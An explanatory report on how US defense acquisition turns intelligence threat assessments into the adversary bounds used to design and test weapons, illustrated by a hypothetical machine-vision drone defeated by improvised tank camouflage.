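# Intelligence threat assessments as the source of adversary bounds in defense acquisition

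## What is an adversary bound, and why does a weapon test need one?

An adversary bound is the set of enemy capabilities that engineers design a weapon to withstand and that testers then try against it. A successful test supports claims only about attackers whose capabilities fall within that set. In US defense acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon develops and buys equipment, the bound comes mainly from intelligence. Analysts describe what a likely enemy can do now and may be able to do later, an intelligence body checks and approves ("validates") the assessment, and engineers and testers use it as their picture of the enemy.

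A hypothetical case shows what the bound is for. An army wants a small drone that circles over an area, uses a camera and a machine-learning model to look for armored vehicles, and dives on what it finds. Testers fly it 1,000 times past real vehicles of the right types, choosing the hour, weather, season, range, viewing angle, and terrain at random for each flight. The model misses the vehicle on 30 flights, so the true miss rate is probably about 2 to 4 percent. The requirement allows 5 percent, so the drone enters service. Then a war starts, and the model begins to miss nine tanks in ten because, within weeks, the enemy has bolted plywood and sheet metal to its tanks to hide their outline and painted broad, irregular stripes over them.

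### Sampled conditions and chosen conditions

The 3 percent was a sound estimate of how often the model fails when conditions come up as often as they did in the trials. Let f(x) be the chance of a miss in condition x. The trials estimate the average of f(x), weighted by how often each condition came up in the draw. But an enemy who can bring about any condition in some set A can raise the chance of a miss to the largest value of f(x) in A. That maximum can be 100 percent even when the average is low, because a condition that almost never comes up in the draw adds almost nothing to the average. Plywood tanks had no chance of coming up, so more flights would not have helped. Flying 100,000 would have narrowed the estimate to about a tenth of a percentage point either side of 3 without testing the model on any plywood tanks.

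For natural hazards, the average is the right thing to measure, because fog does not thicken in response to a camera's weaknesses. An enemy does respond to them, and he repeats whatever works. Against him, the measured miss rate is still useful as a floor, but it does not provide a ceiling. If he does nothing, the drone misses about 3 percent of his tanks, and any sensible choice he makes will raise that rate. He may not even need plywood. If most of the 30 misses happened at dusk in wet snow, he can move his tanks in those conditions.

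Averaging over the enemy's possible choices still requires an assumed enemy, even if each choice is given a probability, such as one in five for plywood or one in twenty for something cleverer. Somebody, presumably an intelligence analyst, has to supply those probabilities. They also depend on the weapon, because once the enemy learns that plywood works, the chance that it will use plywood rises from one in five to something close to certainty. Planners can still use such figures to divide a budget.

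Testers also can't show that the drone works against everyone, because some attacker can always beat it. He might keep his tanks in a tunnel until the last minute, or steal a copy of the model and run it on his own computers until he finds a paint pattern that it never recognizes. To be both useful and possibly true, a claim of resistance therefore has to be limited to a defined set of attackers: against any attacker in the set, the drone misses no more than a stated share of vehicles. Other trades have long made claims this way. Makers sell burglary-resistant safes with a rating of so many minutes against a stated class of tools, and cryptographers call a cipher secure against anyone with less than a stated amount of computing power.

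The description of the set has to cover what the attacker owns (paint, plywood, decoys, jammers), what he knows (for example, from a captured drone), and how much time and how many attempts he gets. For a machine-learning component, it also has to cover things such as whether he could have tampered with the training data.

A claim about "every attacker" is also hard to test because testers can try only a few of the attackers in the set. Some threats can be ranked by strength. A radio link that withstands a jammer of a given power at a given distance will generally withstand a weaker one, so a test against the strongest jammer in the set covers most of the others. Camouflage can't be ranked this way. A model that recognizes a target under one paint scheme may fail on a cheaper, cruder one, and no one can say which pattern is the strongest. Testers then have to judge which members of the set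 are the hardest, and the claim's reliability depends on that judgment.

The drone's failure could therefore have had either of two causes. The test was poor if the set included plywood and the testers never tried it. If the set did not include plywood, the test may have been excellent, and the error was in the assumption about the enemy.

### Who sets the bound, and when

A large weapon program in the United States runs through phases. Officials first study what kind of system would meet a military need. Engineers then work on the riskiest technologies and build prototypes. Full engineering development comes next, followed by production and fielding, then decades of upkeep and upgrades. Three decision points, Milestones A, B and C, divide the phases up to production. At each one, an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program may enter the next phase. Formal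 development begins at Milestone B. Urgent purchases, rapid prototypes and software follow shorter pathways.

A program manager runs the effort day to day and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. During developmental testing, which continues throughout the design work, contractor and government engineers check parts, and later the whole system, against the specifications while changes are still affordable. In operational testing, trained operators use a production-representative system under conditions close to those of war. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a test agency within the military service plans and runs these tests, and the conditions must include the threats "expected within the program's life cycle." The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official outside the programs'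 chain of command, chooses which systems to oversee, monitors their tests and reports on them independently. The milestone decision authority considers those reports but makes the decision himself.

The same instruction requires testers to base the threats they use on the intelligence agencies' latest knowledge, and the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) governs how that knowledge reaches a program. Several agencies contribute, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which validates the threat assessments for the largest programs. Their products include the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, the authoritative assessment of the threats to a single program.

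The 2020 instruction requires program managers to plan for at least the threat expected ten years after initial operational capability, the point at which the first units can use the system. If the drone passes Milestone B in 2027 and reaches its first units in 2033, its engineers need to know in 2027 what camouflage an enemy will use sixteen years later, in 2043. Analysts can observe some of that camouflage today, but they have to forecast most of it.

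The bound also enters the program long before any operational tester sees it. When the Department of Defense invites companies to bid, its staff are supposed to turn the description of the threat into engineering specifications that exceed it. This makes for good design when the description is right, but any error in it can carry into both the design and the test. If the assessment omits plywood, a contractor who builds to it collects no training images of plywood-covered tanks, and testers who work from the same assessment bring no such tanks to the range, so the trial cannot expose the omission.

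The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Official documents use both names for the same department.

### Directive 3000.09 and the word "realistic"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that testing, together with training and doctrine, give "sufficient confidence" that weapons with autonomous functions will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." An adaptive adversary, such as the enemy with the plywood, studies the system and its defenses and changes the attack in response. The directive covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which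 engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The wording has changed once. In the original 2012 directive, the Department of Defense said the measures "will ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and did not mention countermeasures. Scharre (2023), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The verb is softer, but the new phrase about countermeasures both strengthens the requirement, by making explicit that the enemy will try to defeat the weapon, and weakens it, by limiting which attempts count. The changes bring the text closer to what a test can show, since no trial could ensure success against an opponent without limits.

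The directive doesn't say where the limits lie. Its glossary defines seventeen terms, including "operator" and "fielding," but not "realistic," "practicable" or "adaptive." Anyone would agree that an enemy who uses plywood is realistic. But an enemy might also recover a crashed drone and spend six months in a hangar trying thousands of patterns against its camera. A program manager with a schedule to keep might call that far-fetched, while a tester might consider it the obvious thing to do, and the directive's wording is consistent with both views.

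Other passages in the Department of Defense directive do not settle the matter. The section on DOT&E's duties refers to "potential adversary action," the list of what senior officials must verify before they approve an autonomous weapon refers to "possible adversary actions," and a separate clause on modified weapons refers to "expected adversarial countermeasures." The differences may just be loose drafting. Still, far more actions are possible than are expected, so a tester who planned for every possible action would run a very different trial from one who planned for the expected ones.

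Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding; the exceptions are mainly certain defensive and non-lethal systems. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures officials expect against it differ substantially from those expected against the original. Each approval therefore depends on an adversary bound, whether or not anyone recorded it as one. As written, the review requirement applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy changes but the weapon doesn't, a weaker provision applies, under which the military service must monitor the operational environment and identify when changes call for more testing. The Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that the weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data," which suggests that it expects some countermeasures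 to come as a surprise.

The intelligence agencies have no formal part in these reviews. The three approving officials come from policy, from research or acquisition, and from the Joint Staff. Their supporting working group has seats for lawyers, engineers, testers and planners, but none for DIA or any other intelligence office. So the meaning of "realistic" has to come from the general acquisition rules, through the threat assessment the program was already using.

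The 2023 wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that on June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Later that month Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense, objecting to the pace of the rewrite and asking what would mitigate the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter. The 90 days ended in early September 2026, and it is unclear from public documents whether a new text is in force. Congress should know, because the secretary is required by law to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons,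 according to the Congressional Research Service. A new text could reword or drop the countermeasures clause, but testers would still have to decide which enemy to portray.

In practice, then, intelligence analysts decide much of what counts as "realistic," which raises two questions. The first is how good their assessments can be when they must describe an enemy's methods ten or more years ahead, including methods the enemy will think of only after seeing the weapon. The second is who is responsible for the result. The drone misses nine tanks in ten, yet everyone in the following chain can cite a validated document. The analysts reported what their evidence supported, the program manager built to the assessment, the testers tested to it, and the milestone decision authority approved a weapon that had met its requirement.

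## How is a validated threat assessment made?

For a large weapon program, the validated document that everyone in the drone's chain could cite is the VOLT report. Before 2017, it would usually have been a System Threat Assessment Report, which had the same purpose. The Pentagon changed how analysts write these assessments because the old ones came late and program managers made little use of them.

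### From separate reports to a shared library

Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the old reports often ran to several hundred pages and took as long as nine months to write (*Defense Intelligence*, 2016). They said a report tended to reach the program office after the military had approved the weapon's requirements and engineers were well into the design. Program managers then used it mainly to check off a required item before the next milestone meeting. The staff of one program, a replacement for the Air Force's JSTARS radar aircraft, found their report fragmented, hard to navigate and too general to use. DIA determined that as much as 80 percent of the material in such reports repeated other reports and was not specific to any program.

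In November 2013 the assistant secretary of defense for acquisitions had already sent DIA a memorandum asking for improvements. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), program officials had complained that the slow process sometimes left them with out-of-date information. The intelligence agencies had complained that duplicated work was using up their staff. Analysts could address both complaints by writing about each threat once and keeping that text current, so that every program facing the threat could use it.

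DIA began building such a library in fiscal year 2015, and in a trial its staff assembled a report for the new radar aircraft in three months. DIA wrote the new process into a directive in September 2016, and the Department of Defense made it department-wide policy in August 2017. The change was still under way in 2019. Intelligence officials told GAO that year that agreeing on standard contents for the modules and coordinating the work across several intelligence centers had taken longer than they expected.

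Some intended users doubted the project from the start. Army officials told GAO that ready-made modules might give them less detail about their own systems than the old reports did, and some Navy officials feared another long document with too little about their programs. DIA had explained the project badly, and several of these officials thought it was just the old report put online, so their objections are weak evidence about the finished product.

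### How analysts put a report together

A validated threat assessment is built from threat modules, which are reusable assessments of one topic each. In 2019 GAO described a collection of 300 modules on topics such as electronic warfare, air-to-air missiles and adversary tactics, with projections of technologies and trends for the next 20 years. The military services' intelligence centers write modules on the subjects they are responsible for. The National Space Intelligence Center, for instance, covers foreign satellites and the weapons that could attack American ones. Under the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) and the instruction it amends, a module represents the agreed position of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies on its topic, and the center must update it at least every two years.

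The old reports drew on documents called Capstone Threat Assessments, which already had the 20-year horizon and the two-year cycle. With the library, once an analyst revises the module on air-to-air missiles, every program that relies on it has the new text immediately, instead of waiting for someone to rewrite its own report. But an analyst still has to write the update first. The enemy in the drone example needed only a few weeks to fit plywood to his tanks, and a center could meet its two-year deadline and still leave the old description of those tanks in place for most of the war.

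Work on a report for a particular weapon begins with a Threat Steering Group. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which gives program managers optional guidance, lists the group's members as the program office, testers, the program's own intelligence analyst, and a representative of DIA or a service intelligence center. The group reviews the weapon's critical components and its key performance parameters, the few performance figures it must achieve, and decides which threats are relevant. An intelligence center then writes the report, which includes the relevant modules and explains how each one applies to the weapon. The report covers the enemy's strategy and tactics, current and future force size, and weapon performance, as well as trends in technology and the spread of weapons to other countries. The Missile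 Defense Agency, which has no intelligence center of its own, compiles its own report from other centers' modules.

The choice of modules shapes the adversary bound as much as their contents do. For the drone, the group would surely pick modules on armored vehicles and air defenses. It would consider plywood only if some module covered camouflage against machine vision, or if someone in the group thought of it, since DIA lets authors add to what the modules contain. That person would probably be the program's own analyst, who has reason to know how the camera and the model work. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 instruction on acquisition intelligence for the Air Force and Space Force, that analyst takes program direction from the program manager, whose schedule suffers if the list of threats grows. As safeguards, the department tells analysts to report biased analysis through their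 chain of command or an ombudsman, and the intelligence agencies have a seat in the steering group, so the program does not define the adversary alone.

The size of the program determines who validates the report. A program counts as major if the department expects to spend more than $525 million on its research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. DIA validates the reports for major programs whose milestone decisions belong to the Pentagon's chief acquisition official rather than to a military service, and for a corresponding class of large information systems. The public rules are less clear about programs below that level. The U.S. Space Force has its intelligence center produce validated assessments and requires DIA's validation only for the top category. This suggests that the same center both writes and validates the assessments for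 other programs, which could easily include a cheap drone.

Major programs generally need a VOLT report at set points, including production decisions and operational testing. A program manager can seek a waiver for documents that regulations require. The Air Force instruction requires the manager to record the waiver in the acquisition strategy, the program's overall plan, but does not name the official who may grant it. Outsiders have little chance of checking this against real reports, because even the Department of Defense's model reports are on classified networks.

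### What validators check

Validators examine four things, which GAO lists in its 2019 audit:

1. The report includes appropriate and complete intelligence.
2. It is consistent with existing intelligence positions, with the evidence and with analytic standards.
3. Its authors used accepted methods of analysis.
4. It complies with the defense intelligence agencies' directives.

The four checks do not cover whether the forecast will prove right. A validator can complete them on the day the report arrives, when he cannot yet check a description of enemy camouflage in 2043. He could check how often the same center's forecasts from 15 years ago came true, but none of the four checks calls for that either.

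The checks are still worth making. An analyst who gathers all the evidence and reasons carefully from it will presumably be right more often than one who does not, and a complete report is less likely to omit a threat that another office already knows about. The checks work best on errors like that omission, where some agency already has the correct information. They do little when every agency has missed the same thing, because a report that repeats the shared mistake is consistent with existing positions. The second check may even make an unusual forecast harder to publish. An analyst who expected plywood on tanks before anyone had seen it there would have to defend a departure from the established view with little evidence.

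DIA also validates computer models of enemy weapons, but there validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real weapon's performance for a given use. If a modeled missile flies farther than the real one, validation should reveal the difference. A forecast can't yet be compared with a real object. Someone who reads in a test report that the threat was "validated" may well assume it was compared with reality, when the validators may only have confirmed that analysts followed the proper procedure.

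### How far ahead the assessment must look

The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction sets a minimum horizon of ten years after initial operational capability (IOC+10). This minimum applies when officials compare possible solutions, write the acquisition strategy and engineering plan, and plan developmental and operational tests.

A module that forecasts 20 years ahead covers IOC+10 only if the weapon enters service within ten years of the module's date. The drone meets this condition, because a module written in 2027 runs to 2047 and the drone's engineers need a forecast only to 2043. A bomber that starts development in 2027 and reaches its first squadron in 2040 needs a forecast to 2050, three years past the end of the same module. Its designers presumably have to extend the forecast themselves, or begin without those three years and hope that later editions bring no surprises. Ten years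 is also short compared with the working life of many weapons. If the bomber flies until 2080, the IOC+10 minimum covers the first quarter of its service, and the rest depends on later updates and upgrades.

The instruction does not specify how likely a threat must be to count as the threat at IOC+10. Suppose analysts think an enemy missile will probably reach 200 km by then, with a one-in-ten chance that it reaches 300 km. An engineering specification of 220 km would exceed the likely range, as the rules require, but fall well short of 300 km. Designing for 300 km might be enormously expensive. The department leaves that choice to the people who write and use the report, so two programs with equally valid assessments could be working to very different standards of caution.

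### Critical intelligence parameters

Because forecasts can be wrong, the department also uses critical intelligence parameters (CIPs) as warnings. A CIP is a threshold of enemy capability that, if crossed, would seriously degrade or defeat the weapon. The official definition is in a DIA directive on the Pentagon's secret network, but the public guidebook and the services' instructions give similar versions. The 2025 Air Force instruction suggests basing CIPs on measurable things, such as armor thickness, radar cross-section (how large an object appears to a radar) and acoustic characteristics. It also tells analysts to consider the enemy's tactics and likely use of the equipment.

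The program's sponsors and intelligence analysts propose CIPs soon after the key performance parameters are fixed, because the two are closely linked. A key performance parameter describes what the weapon must do, and the matching CIP describes what the enemy would need to stop it. The program submits each CIP to an intelligence center as a formal request, and the CIP then appears on the program's page in the threat library. The center watches for signs that the enemy is approaching the CIP's threshold.

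In a hypothetical example, the Air Force wants an aircraft that can launch a missile from 120 km away at a target with a search radar beside it, and the aircraft must stay undetected until it launches. In 2027, the enemy's best radar could detect the aircraft at 90 km. Analysts project that this range will be 105 km in 2033, when the first squadron is due, and 115 km in 2043. The design would therefore still have a 5 km margin in 2043, and the program sets a critical intelligence parameter (CIP): an enemy ground radar that can detect this aircraft at 120 km or more.

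Analysts cannot observe how well a foreign radar detects an aircraft that does not exist yet, so they work from something they can estimate, such as the radar's transmitting power. If nothing else changes, detection range grows with the fourth root of power, because the signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back. To increase the range from 90 km to 120 km, the enemy needs (120/90)⁴, or about 3.2, times the power. In 2030 the intelligence center learns that the enemy is testing a radar with four times the power. Its range against the aircraft would be 90 × 4^(1/4), or about 127 km, and analysts expect the first units to have the radar in 2034. The forecast was too low, and the design no longer works as intended.

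The program manager now has to call a meeting of the Configuration Steering Board, a group that reviews changes to a program's requirements and significant changes to its design. The board could ask engineers to reduce the aircraft's radar cross-section. Detection range also depends on the fourth root of cross-section, so a cut of a little more than a fifth would bring the range back under 120 km. The board could also pay for a missile with a longer range, add a jammer, or tell pilots to approach behind hills. Reshaping the aircraft might be affordable in 2030 but ruinously expensive in 2035, so the Department of Defense aims to plan and fund upgrades before a breach can occur. The board meeting is compulsory only after a breach, and the rule requires the board to address remedies but doesn't dictate which one to choose or guarantee money for it.

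The breach in this example could occur when the new radar works on a test range in 2030 or when soldiers start using it in 2034. Under the Department of Defense's guidebook, a CIP is breached when advances in the enemy's capability exceed it, which fits either date. The U.S. Space Force tells its intelligence center to warn programs of impending breaches caused by an enemy's "demonstrated" capability. That wording would favor 2030, if American intelligence saw the test and understood it.

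Warning of a breach also depends on analysts having time to monitor the CIPs. The Department of Defense's Air Force instruction calls for continuous monitoring but describes it as "resource dependent," and asks for forecasts of breaches only "as able." Both qualifiers reflect a shortage of analysts, and a program manager who hears nothing cannot tell whether the threat is unchanged or the center has been busy with other work.

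A more basic limit is that a CIP covers only what somebody thought to measure. An enemy could find the aircraft with a network of cheap infrared cameras without ever breaching the radar parameter. The method suits threats that rise along a scale, such as jamming power or missile range. The drone's engineers would have trouble writing a CIP for camouflage, because plywood has no measurable threshold comparable to 120 km.

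### The enemy's response to the weapon itself

Threat analysts sometimes use the term "reactive threat" for the changes an enemy would make because the new weapon exists. Plywood would belong in this category. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction does not use the term. It defines a threat as an adversary's intention and capability to do harm, together with the strengths that could limit a mission or reduce a weapon's effectiveness. This definition is broad enough to include a response to the weapon, but it does not require analysts to imagine one.

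The library's design makes the omission more likely to matter. Analysts write each module for dozens of programs to use, so it has to describe what the enemy is doing in general. A reaction to the drone could appear only in the part of the VOLT report that explains how each module bears on that program. Cutting the repetition out of the old reports was sensible, but the remaining fifth or so was where an author could have considered how the enemy would respond to this particular weapon. An author who now spends three months on a report instead of nine may have less time to do that.

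Existing guidance comes close in two places. The Department of Defense requires a program's plan for protecting its secrets to include an analysis of what an enemy could learn through reverse engineering, which is how he might find out what fools the drone's camera. But that analysis is meant to prevent the loss of secrets, and the instruction does not tell threat analysts to assume that the loss has happened. The U.S. Space Force advises sponsors of a new requirement to identify emerging technologies that would significantly degrade the required capability if someone fielded them. This is closer to the right exercise because it starts with the weapon's weaknesses and then considers how an enemy could exploit them. However, it concerns new technology, and an enemy may need only ordinary materials, such as those sold at a lumber yard.

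### The rules at the end of 2026

Parts of this procedure relied on the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Joint Staff reviewed and approved military requirements. Each requirement needed an intelligence certification, a finding that it properly accounted for the threat and that the intelligence agencies could support the weapon. JCIDS rules also governed the Joint Staff's review of CIP breaches.

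JCIDS no longer applies to new programs. In the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a memorandum of August 20, 2025, the secretary ordered a major reform to speed up the process, involve industry earlier and tie requirements more closely to budgets. The Joint Force Requirements Process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Programs already in JCIDS follow a transition plan that the Joint Staff issued in August 2025. The services are still writing their own rules to match, and the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) applies until permanent rules are ready.

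The rules on threat assessments have changed less. The Defense Acquisition University records an April 8, 2026 change to Instruction 5000.02, on acquisition pathways, but lists no new edition of the 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence. The Space Force still cited the 2020 text as a governing rule in February 2026. IOC+10, the CIPs and the duty to convene a board after a breach therefore appear to remain in force, although some of the 2020 text's cross-references lead to a manual that the Joint Staff has replaced. A federal statute on acquisition strategies also requires programs to take account of intelligence, and the department cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

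The U.S. Space Force has gone furthest in rebuilding the intelligence certification. Since April 2026, its intelligence chief has had to certify each requirement twice, once when it enters the approval system and again before officials certify the acquisition strategy. This rule applies on every pathway, including to secret programs. The Space Force also asks for an assessment of the threat at first use and throughout the requirement's expected life, which for a long-lived satellite could extend well beyond IOC+10.

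Programs on faster pathways often do not need a VOLT report. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the requirement covers major capability programs, which follow the full sequence of milestones, and any program on DOT&E's oversight list. For rapid prototyping and urgent purchases, managers should ask for a report if the intelligence agencies have time to write one. The guidebook also lists the VOLT report among the products that can support software programs, but does not generally require it for them. On every pathway, however, managers must use VOLT reports and other intelligence products when they assess cybersecurity risks. The guidebook does not explain how a manager should meet this requirement if the program has no report.

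The Space Force is stricter with its fast programs, at least in its written rules. Analysts in its rapid capabilities office must request a tailored threat assessment for every new program, in time to support the program's milestones. They must also judge whether the risk of proceeding without intelligence support is acceptable, based partly on other demands on scarce intelligence staff. A program that depends on intelligence then needs a threat support plan, and the analysts must tell its manager about any gaps.

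A program without a formal report can use an assessment by its own analyst. The Department of Defense encourages analysts to write tailored assessments from published intelligence, open sources and unfinished reporting, and describes these as often better than nothing. They may be more useful than that, because an analyst who works beside the drone's engineers and writes a ten-page assessment in a fortnight might well think of plywood before a distant center does. But nobody has to validate the assessment. If the army bought the drone as an urgent purchase and DOT&E did not put it on the oversight list, the assessment could be the only description of the enemy that the drone's designers and testers ever had.

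## How does the assessment become the adversary in the test?

For a test, someone has to turn the VOLT report's account of enemy equipment and tactics into tanks, jammers and people on a test range, or into computer models of them. Three Department of Defense (DoD) manuals that took effect in December 2024 govern most of this work. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) covers the overall test plan. DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) covers tests against enemy attack, and DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers models and other stand-ins.

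Suppose the analysts who wrote the drone's VOLT report did unusually well. They wrote that enemy crews will probably hang more camouflage nets and, with low confidence, that crews who have encountered a weapon with machine vision may build solid covers that change a tank's outline. The adversary bound therefore includes plywood covers, but they can still be left out at several points before the trial.

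### The test plan

The test and evaluation master plan sets out a program's tests, their purposes and their funding. The program manager charters a working group of testers, engineers and other specialists to write it. DoD calls the VOLT report "critical" to the plan's focus and scope. The group must describe the threats the weapon will encounter, and must describe and justify the threats testers will evaluate it against.

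The list of threats in the test can be shorter than the list of threats the system will encounter. For the drone, the longer list might include "camouflage" and the test list only "camouflage nets", because the army already owns nets. Low-confidence judgments are the most likely to be left out, because a planner with a fixed budget can justify omitting a threat that the analysts doubted.

DOT&E approves the plan, including its projected funding, if the program is on the oversight list. Otherwise the milestone decision authority approves it, so the same official may decide both whether a cheap drone goes ahead and whether its test includes enough of the enemy threat. Operational testing can't start until one of them has approved the plan.

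The group updates the plan at each decision point and after major program changes. DoD's examples of these changes include funding, acquisition and capability updates, but not new intelligence. Testers must still use the latest intelligence when they run the test, so they should use a module that analysts revise a month after the plan's approval. By then, however, the plan has already allocated the money for targets and jammers.

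### The mission-based risk assessment

The working group also uses a mission-based risk assessment to decide which threats to test. Its members break the weapon's mission into functions and identify the critical ones. They describe the system in detail, including its software, data flows and suppliers, and list the places where an attacker could reach it. They then use intelligence on current and emerging threats, or on families of threats where details are missing, to work out how each threat could disrupt a critical function. Operators, maintainers and engineers contribute what they know. The group produces a list of attack scenarios and recommends fixes and tests.

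The risk assessment is the step most likely to add something to the adversary, because it starts from the weapon, while a threat module starts from the enemy. One of the drone's critical functions is recognizing an armored vehicle, which depends on how the vehicle looks to the camera. Anyone who asks who could change a tank's appearance will soon think of its crew. DoD also tells the group to consider threats unique to a system's AI components, which should prompt that question even if the VOLT report never mentions camouflage.

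But the group can't test every scenario it thinks of, so it has to rank them. DoD wants them "grounded in realistic threat scenarios" and refers to "expected threats," which raises the same problem as the word "realistic" in Directive 3000.09. An engineer's own scenario will probably rank below one backed by a validated assessment, even if the engineer is right. The group must update the assessment at each acquisition decision, and later as the threat evolves, so low-ranked scenarios do get reconsidered.

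### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy

In operational tests, where applicable, DoD requires testers to represent the adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action." Military planners have long prepared for both what the enemy will probably do and what would hurt their own side most. The rule is useful for testers because the likely enemy alone could be quite weak. In the drone's case, nets are the likely course of action, and testers would have to include the solid covers as the dangerous one.

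The word "validated" limits how dangerous the enemy in the test can be. Testers must portray the worst course of action that an intelligence body has endorsed, which may be much milder than the worst one a real enemy could take. If the analysts had left out their low-confidence sentence, a test against nets alone could have met the requirement.

Which enemy action is most dangerous also depends on whom it endangers. For a brigade commander, it may be a massed night attack under heavy jamming. Plywood on the tanks would do the brigade no direct harm, but it would make the drone nearly useless. A tester who relies on an account of the enemy's war plans to choose the most dangerous action could stage an impressive attack that barely tests the drone's camera. To avoid this, he has to read the intelligence alongside the risk assessment.

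### Surrogates and their accreditation

Testers seldom have the enemy's current equipment, so they use threat surrogates, which are hardware, software or teams that stand in for an enemy capability. A surrogate may be an old tank with a new shell, a transmitter that imitates a foreign radar, or a group of hackers who copy a foreign intelligence service's methods. The program manager must set up a threat working group. The Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing requires the manager to make sure surrogates are ready early. A separate group, responsible for tests against live threats, must ask an intelligence organization to help analyze the threats and to identify criteria for judging the surrogates.

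Accreditation is the official decision that a model or surrogate is good enough for a particular test. For models in operational tests, the military service's test agency makes that decision. Under DoD's manual, the agency first writes down how much error it will accept. Specialists then compare the model with data and report how uncertain its results are, and the agency accredits the model or refuses. For programs on the oversight list, DOT&E approves the modeling strategy and reviews the plans and reports, but it doesn't accredit the model.

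Accreditation covers only the stated use. The VOLT report might describe a 1,000-watt jammer 10 km from the drone, while the range allows testers only 100 watts because a stronger signal would disrupt local telephones. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a 100-watt jammer about 3.2 km away delivers the same power to the drone's antenna. But if the drone flies 1 km above the ground, the signal arrives from about 18 degrees below the horizontal instead of 6. The weaker jammer is therefore a fair surrogate for testing whether the receiver tolerates that much power, but a poor one for testing whether the antenna, which may respond differently at steep angles, blocks a distant jammer.

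Finding something to compare the surrogate with is harder. DoD wants modelers to repeatedly predict a result, run a live test and refine the model. They can do that with a model of their own drone, but if nobody has captured the enemy jammer, they can check its surrogate only against what intelligence has gathered or inferred about it. The surrogate may then accurately reproduce a mistaken assessment.

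Any carpenter can build a plywood cover like the enemy's, but testers still have to choose which covers to build. Suppose they build four and fly the drone 50 times against each. The 200 flights give good estimates for those four covers but much less information about covers in general. If the drone recognizes the tanks under all four, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 53 percent of possible covers would defeat it. Even that conclusion holds only if the four were a random draw from the covers enemy crews might use, and the crews won't choose at random.

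### The office between the analysts and the testers

DOT&E and DIA jointly run an office for these problems, the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA). Since 2000, its DIA analysts, engineers and modelers have supplied testers with intelligence and overseen the checking of surrogates against the real threats. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* reports that in fiscal year 2025 the office managed 130 intelligence analysis projects and supported 14 efforts to validate threat representations, including some for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. Its staff also completed 20 models of radio-frequency and infrared threats and more than 50 detailed models that can imitate electronic warfare in a closed loop, meaning the simulated threat reacts during the engagement.

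TETRA also carries information back from testers to analysts. During a review of the VOLT report for the national missile defense system, TETRA staff identified emerging threats and passed DOT&E's concerns to the report's author at the intelligence center. For an autonomous transport vehicle program, TETRA worked with a test center that can imitate enemy lasers aimed at the vehicle's lidar, the laser sensor it uses to measure distances.

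TETRA keeps a database of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and items of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats. The ratio of these two numbers doesn't measure coverage, because a single radar may have several representations, one target may stand in for several vehicles, and some of the items aren't surrogates. Like the count of 130 projects, these figures measure activity rather than how closely the surrogates resemble the enemy.

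### The trial itself

Before a test, planners must describe how conditions on the range differ from the operational environment defined by the intelligence agencies. They must also list the threats that the test team will portray, with the validation and accreditation status of each. The limitations they state should include safety rules, limits on jamming and simulated parts of the test. A careful reader of the plan can therefore see how the enemy on the range differs from the one in the assessment.

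DoD's rules for cyber tests come closest to portraying an adaptive adversary. They tell planners to allow the cyber test team "freedom of exploration" within the limits of safety, law and the test plan. Testers must exploit weaknesses they discover during the work as well as those they already knew about. Electronic warfare teams get similar freedom to build representative environments. For physical threats, the rules emphasize justifying the number of test events and the engagement conditions in advance.

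That makes sense for destructive tests, where each shot may use up an expensive vehicle, but it suits camouflage badly. A sergeant who plays the enemy might notice on the first morning that the drone misses every tank with a board above the gun barrel. In a war, he would put boards on all his tanks by evening, but in the trial he probably has to use the next cover on the schedule, because changing the schedule would spoil the comparison the statisticians designed. The planners could set aside a few days at the end for him to try to beat the drone however he can, but the manual doesn't require this for physical threats.

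### Missile defense and the "parametric threat space"

Most of this chain is classified. The fullest public account of a case where it went wrong is GAO's 2019 audit of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the radars, interceptors and command systems meant to shoot down ballistic missiles. When the Defense Department set up the agency in 2002, it exempted the agency from the standard process for setting requirements so that it could field limited defenses quickly and improve them later. In that process, intelligence officials help decide which threats a weapon must face, but the agency could largely choose how much to involve them.

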